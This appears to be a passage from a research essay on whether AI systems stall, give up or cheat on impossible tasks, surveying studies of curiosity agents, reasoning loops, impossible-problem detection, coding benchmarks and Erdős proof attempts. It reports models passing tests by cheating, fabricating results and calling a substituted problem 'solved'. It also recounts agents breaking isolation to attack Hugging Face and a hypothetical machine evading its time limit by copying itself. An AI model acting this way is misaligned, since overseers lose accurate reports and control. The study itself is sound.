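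Engineers already build such limits into hardware. A watchdog timer restarts a computer if its software fails to report within a set time. In 1997 the Mars Pathfinder lander kept restarting because a low-priority task was holding a resource that an urgent task needed, and the urgent task missed its deadline. The restarts kept the lander from freezing permanently, but the problem recurred until engineers on Earth sent a fix. A watchdog for the malaria machine would need to record which subproblem had used up the time, or the machine might restart and go back to the same proof. The limit would also have to cover total time, since the machine could otherwise split an endless proof into an endless series of one-hour tasks.

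A machine that can rewrite itself might remove the limit. Its goal determines whether it has a reason to do so. If its goal is to reduce malaria and it predicts that an endless search would take computing time from that work, removing the limit has lower expected utility than keeping it. It might raise a 100-hour limit to 200 hours after getting a faster computer, but it would still have a reason to keep some limit.

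A machine that ranks proof of its own soundness above everything else would treat any limit as an obstacle and, if it could, raise the proof's share of its time from 1% to 100%. Bostrom's paperclip counter would have a similar reason to remove a limit on recounting if its goal ignored the time and resources this used. Engineers could put the timer in hardware that the machine can't alter, but a sufficiently capable machine might copy itself to a computer without one. A limit is more likely to last if the machine's goal includes saving time and resources, because removing the limit would then work against that goal.

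## What present AI systems do with tasks they cannot complete

Nobody has built a machine that ranks a proof of its own soundness above everything else, so we can't observe whether it would keep a limit on its search. But researchers have given weaker systems many impossible tasks, some of them by accident. Some systems got stuck, while others rejected the task, cheated, or continued until their budget ran out. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, whose output length researchers measure in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word.

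### The noisy TV

An early example of a stall comes from reinforcement learning. An agent in a maze may wander for a long time before it finds anything that earns a reward, so designers often add a second reward for curiosity. In a common version, the agent predicts what it will see next and gets more reward when its prediction is wrong, which draws it towards unfamiliar places. If the maze contains a television that shows random pictures, the agent can never learn to predict them, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching and has a reason to stay.

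In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave curious agents an action that changed the channel. Both kinds of agent they tested learned far more slowly, though in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the maze's goal consistently. Burda and colleagues also point out that this can happen without randomness, because a regular process can look just as unpredictable to an agent that learns badly or sees only part of its surroundings.

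The noisy TV problem and its first remedy both date from 1991. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent only for errors that shrink over time. An agent watching a television that shows random digits from 0 to 9 will guess wrong 90% of the time, however long it watches. If its reward equals its error rate, it receives 0.9 per step forever. If its reward is the fall in its error rate, it receives nothing from the television, but a total of 0.5 from a new corridor where its error rate falls from 90% to 40%. Under this second rule, no place can give the agent more than 0.9 in total, so it eventually does better to move on.

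Other remedies have had mixed results. Some agents learn to ignore whatever their own actions cannot affect, but this fails if the agent can change the television's channel. Counting visits to each place works in small grid worlds, but an agent in a larger environment rarely sees exactly the same thing twice. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) used a maze where the agent carried the television with it to test a method whose supporters had claimed it would avoid the problem. The television still produced the highest curiosity rewards, and adding a memory of past surprises made it less attractive but did not eliminate the problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still called the problem unsolved and returned to rewarding progress.

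The agent in front of the television is collecting the reward its designers set up while making no progress on the task they care about. It isn't in an intelligence trap, because it isn't trying to settle anything. Rewarding an agent for effort that leads nowhere is enough to stall it, even without a certainty requirement. Schmidhuber's remedy works like a stopping rule, but it suits some subproblems better than others. An agent rewarded for visible progress might also abandon a proof that it could finish, since a proof can look hopeless until the last step.

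### Long reasoning and loops

Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, sometimes keep working on a question that cannot be answered. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions that lacked a necessary fact. The simplest was "What is the value of *a*?", with no other information. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes, and then answered 2.

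They also removed one necessary number from each of 582 school-level maths questions. The table compares the average length of the models' responses with and without that number. The last column gives the share of incomplete questions where the model pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, incomplete question | Pointed out the gap |
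|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 (no reasoning training) | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when the question had no answer, and most were worse than models without reasoning training at identifying such questions as unanswerable. Fan and colleagues found that the reasoning models often detected early that information was missing but did not act on this. They went back over the question and guessed what the user might have meant. This resembles the trap argument, since the models kept working on a question despite having reason to think it was impossible. But they eventually stopped, usually by giving an answer they had no basis for. The models without reasoning training didn't do especially well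 either, as GPT-4o failed to detect the missing information more than half the time.

Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes a longer fixation, which occurred while Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing the video game *Pokémon Blue*. Guards block the way to one city until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake they want tea instead, which doesn't exist in the original. The model apparently confused the two versions and spent many hours looking for the tea. According to the report, false information is hard to correct once it gets into the goals and summaries that the model writes for itself and reads again later.

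For those hours the model fit the definition of an intelligence trap quite well, since it treated the tea as necessary, could not get it, and kept searching. But it was stuck because of a false belief, and it would have moved on at once if it had been told about the vending machine. It eventually finished the game.

Some models also get stuck repeating the same text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested several openly available reasoning models on problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. All the models looped at low "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family, and harder problems caused more loops in most models. With no randomness, a small model called OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while the model whose outputs it was trained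 on hardly looped.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) found severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it covered, including some that are not openly available. Loops generally began when the reasoning reached an impasse. Once a loop had started, the repeated text tended to keep it going.

A looping model has stalled, since it keeps producing tokens without making progress, but it hasn't refused to accept an uncertain answer. A simple counter could end the loop, as with the wasp at its burrow. A counter would be less useful against the self-doubt that Fan and colleagues describe, because a model can express the same doubt in new words each time. Both studies of loops predate the leading models of late 2026, so they don't show how often those models loop. Outsiders can also deliberately make a model reason for too long by planting distracting material in the text it reads.

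### Recognising that a task is impossible

A model that recognises an impossible task can say so and stop, but researchers don't always give it credit for this. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a widely discussed paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on progressively harder versions of several puzzles. In one, a variant of McCarthy's missionaries and cannibals, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models failed every version with more than five pairs, which the paper took as evidence of a limit on their reasoning.

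*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that those versions have no solution. With a boat that holds three people, at most five pairs can cross. It found that models could handle more than 100 pairs when tested only on solvable versions. The original failures don't show whether the models could solve the puzzle or recognise an impossible version, because the scoring looked for a correct list of moves and none existed.

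Later studies have directly measured whether models recognize unsolvable tasks, with very different results. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four older models 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution. The models could declare a task unsolvable, but did so in fewer than 10% of the attempts where this was correct. They also almost never gave up on a task that they could have solved.

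*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other it should hold back. The models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they should hold back. Every model except Claude Opus 4.7 did worse at holding back than at acting. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, at 91.7% when it should act and 43.6% when it should hold back.

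The newest models do much better on at least one kind of impossible problem. For *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. The two problems in each pair differed in a single number or assumption, which made one solvable and the other physically impossible. In one impossible problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down, and a gauge reading contradicts how the beam would move. The instructions allowed the reply "cannot solve" but did not warn that a problem might be flawed.

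Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, the older Opus 4.8 rejected seven, and the small model Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Skill at mechanics doesn't fully explain the differences. GPT-5.5 solved fewer problems than Opus 4.8 on a separate set of 25 solvable ones (16 versus 19), but it rejected 28 of the impossible problems, four times as many.

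Three recent models, including Opus 5, failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times in total. In 11 of these cases, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version, and reported the original as "solved". Premise 4 of the trap argument is that the agent will not replace an impossible problem with an easier one, but these models did. This avoids a stall but creates a different danger, because software that reads only the word "solved" would pass on an answer to a different question.

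Whether a model rejects an impossible task also depends on how the question is asked. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, asked 12 models about designs at known distances from the point of failure. Three accepted beams loaded 10 to 30% beyond collapse when they had to give a full answer, although they could calculate the collapse load precisely in a separate question. When asked only whether a design was feasible, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible new design and no possible ones. A model can therefore work on a task it could recognise as impossible, because nobody asked whether the task was possible.

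### Cheating

A model that cannot complete a coding task may also be able to cheat to pass its tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing programming tasks and changed their automatic tests to contradict the written specification. For instance, the specification might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. A program can then pass only by violating the specification, so every pass counts as cheating. Models were instructed to stop and explain the conflict if a test was wrong.

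On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when the tests had one wrong expected value and 54% when they contradicted each other. On shorter, single-file problems with one wrong value, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some models cheated much less when Zhong and colleagues gave them a clear way to end the attempt and call for a human. On the contradictory SWE-bench tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The change had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

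These rates are approximate because the benchmark's own changes broke some of the test files. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), this happened in 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests. Some of the broken files would not compile, so a model that edited one might partly have been repairing it.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested the same idea with newer models on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and said that a task would be accepted when all its tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

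| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts in which the report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 attempts. The other models' reasoning mentioned the conflict in 97% of the attempts where they cheated, so they had usually identified the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected all 200 shortcuts offered in earlier written dilemmas, so a model's answers about cheating may be a poor guide to what it does.

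Much of the cheating seems to come from unclear instructions. An agent told to follow the specification and pass every test cannot do both when the two conflict. Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 attempts that followed.

They also found that models cheated more when the instructions said that the agent had already failed and been criticised several times. In this analysis, which they had not planned in advance, the cheating rate of the three models they first saw cheat rose from 68% to 86%. Like Simon's house seller, who lowers the price after a run of refusals, these models lowered their standard for what counted as a solution. This kept them from getting stuck but gave the user a program that didn't do what the specification said.

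Models also cheat on tasks that are merely hard. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its document on the model, as quoted by R&D World.

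In the most serious case, a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July 2026, each agent had to break into a practice target in a particular way. For some targets this was impossible, though nobody had intended that. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

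METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the automatic scorer worked, not stealing the answers. The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and many worked for days on ways around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

The agents' behaviour was much closer to Bostrom's infrastructure profusion than to a stall. They could not complete their tasks honestly and were unsure whether a dishonest answer would pass, so they tried to get information and computers that belonged to someone else. But they were trying to get a passing score, and METR doesn't suggest that they needed to be certain of it. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

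The incident also counts against the suggestion, made in writing on "stoppers", that impossible tasks could be used to contain an AI system, because such tasks gave many of these agents a reason to look for a way out of the test.

### Running out of money

Cheating is much harder when a small, trusted program checks every step of the answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, used such a checker for a set of unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of these problems, chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A model has to prove or disprove each one in the proof assistant Lean.

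Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 problems in which each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. The four other models solved none, and every unsuccessful attempt ended when its budget ran out. Epoch AI had calculated Astra's spending using another model's lower prices, so Astra's unsuccessful attempts actually cost about $550 each.

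Adamczewski and Bloom note that a conjecture might be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither a proof nor a disproof exists. A model working on such a conjecture would be like the malaria machine searching for an impossible proof. The budget ends the attempt, so no one has to find out whether the search was hopeless. A related set of open problems from Epoch AI also has a budget, which *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives as one million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that 10 to 40% of the problems in that set are unsolvable.

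A fixed limit also ends some searches that would have succeeded. Epoch AI made many further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and solved three more of the Erdős problems. One of the solutions took $1,384 and 84 hours. Altogether the attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. On 56 of the remaining problems, 172 attempts produced no solution.

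Other people and other AI systems have since solved more of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. At least 15 of the 66 problems that Astra failed to solve within the original budget were therefore solvable, and an agent that took an exhausted budget as proof of impossibility would have been wrong about all of those. The bounded-rationality argument recommends simply moving on, which avoids that mistake and would have let the agent return to the problems with more money.

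### From present systems to a superintelligence

The Erdős agents worked until they found a solution or reached a limit, and the studies of coding and planning also capped the number of attempts or actions. These limits make it hard to learn how long a present system would keep going by itself. A superintelligence that controlled its own computers would have no such limit unless it chose to keep one.

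The Erdős problems come closest to testing a certainty requirement, because only a complete, checked proof counts. Every attempt that failed to find a proof used up its whole budget, as the trap argument would predict. But the set-up offered no reward for stopping early and no other task to go back to, so this is weak evidence about the malaria machine, which has other work to do. Most of the other studies did not require certainty.

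Models' tendency to substitute something else for an impossible task probably comes partly from training. Developers mostly reward finished work, and a chain of reasoning that never reaches an answer gets no reward. This makes present models more likely to answer a different question, or to cheat, than to keep trying for ever. But developers could train models to persist, and the Erdős results give them a reason to, because longer attempts solved problems that shorter ones did not. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident was an internal OpenAI model that the company called highly persistent. More persistent models would give up later, and that incident suggests that some would use the extra time to look for ways round the task.

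Newer models also recognise some impossible tasks much better than older ones. Rejections rose from seven with Opus 4.8 to 30 with Opus 5.5. This trend doesn't necessarily extend to every subproblem in the trap argument. A model can find the flaw in a mechanics problem by doing the calculation and comparing the result with the gauge, but it has no general method for finding out that a conjecture is unprovable, and greater intelligence wouldn't provide one. A superintelligence might therefore reject every badly posed question immediately and still have to decide how long to search for a proof that may not exist.

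In a closer test, researchers would give an agent a useful main task but tell it to first prove something that can't be proved, choosing a case where the agent couldn't easily tell. The agent would be free to report the difficulty, settle for a weaker result or return to the main task, and its budget would be large enough that it wouldn't be forced to stop. Researchers could then vary how strictly the instructions required a proof and see whether stricter instructions led the agent to neglect the main task.
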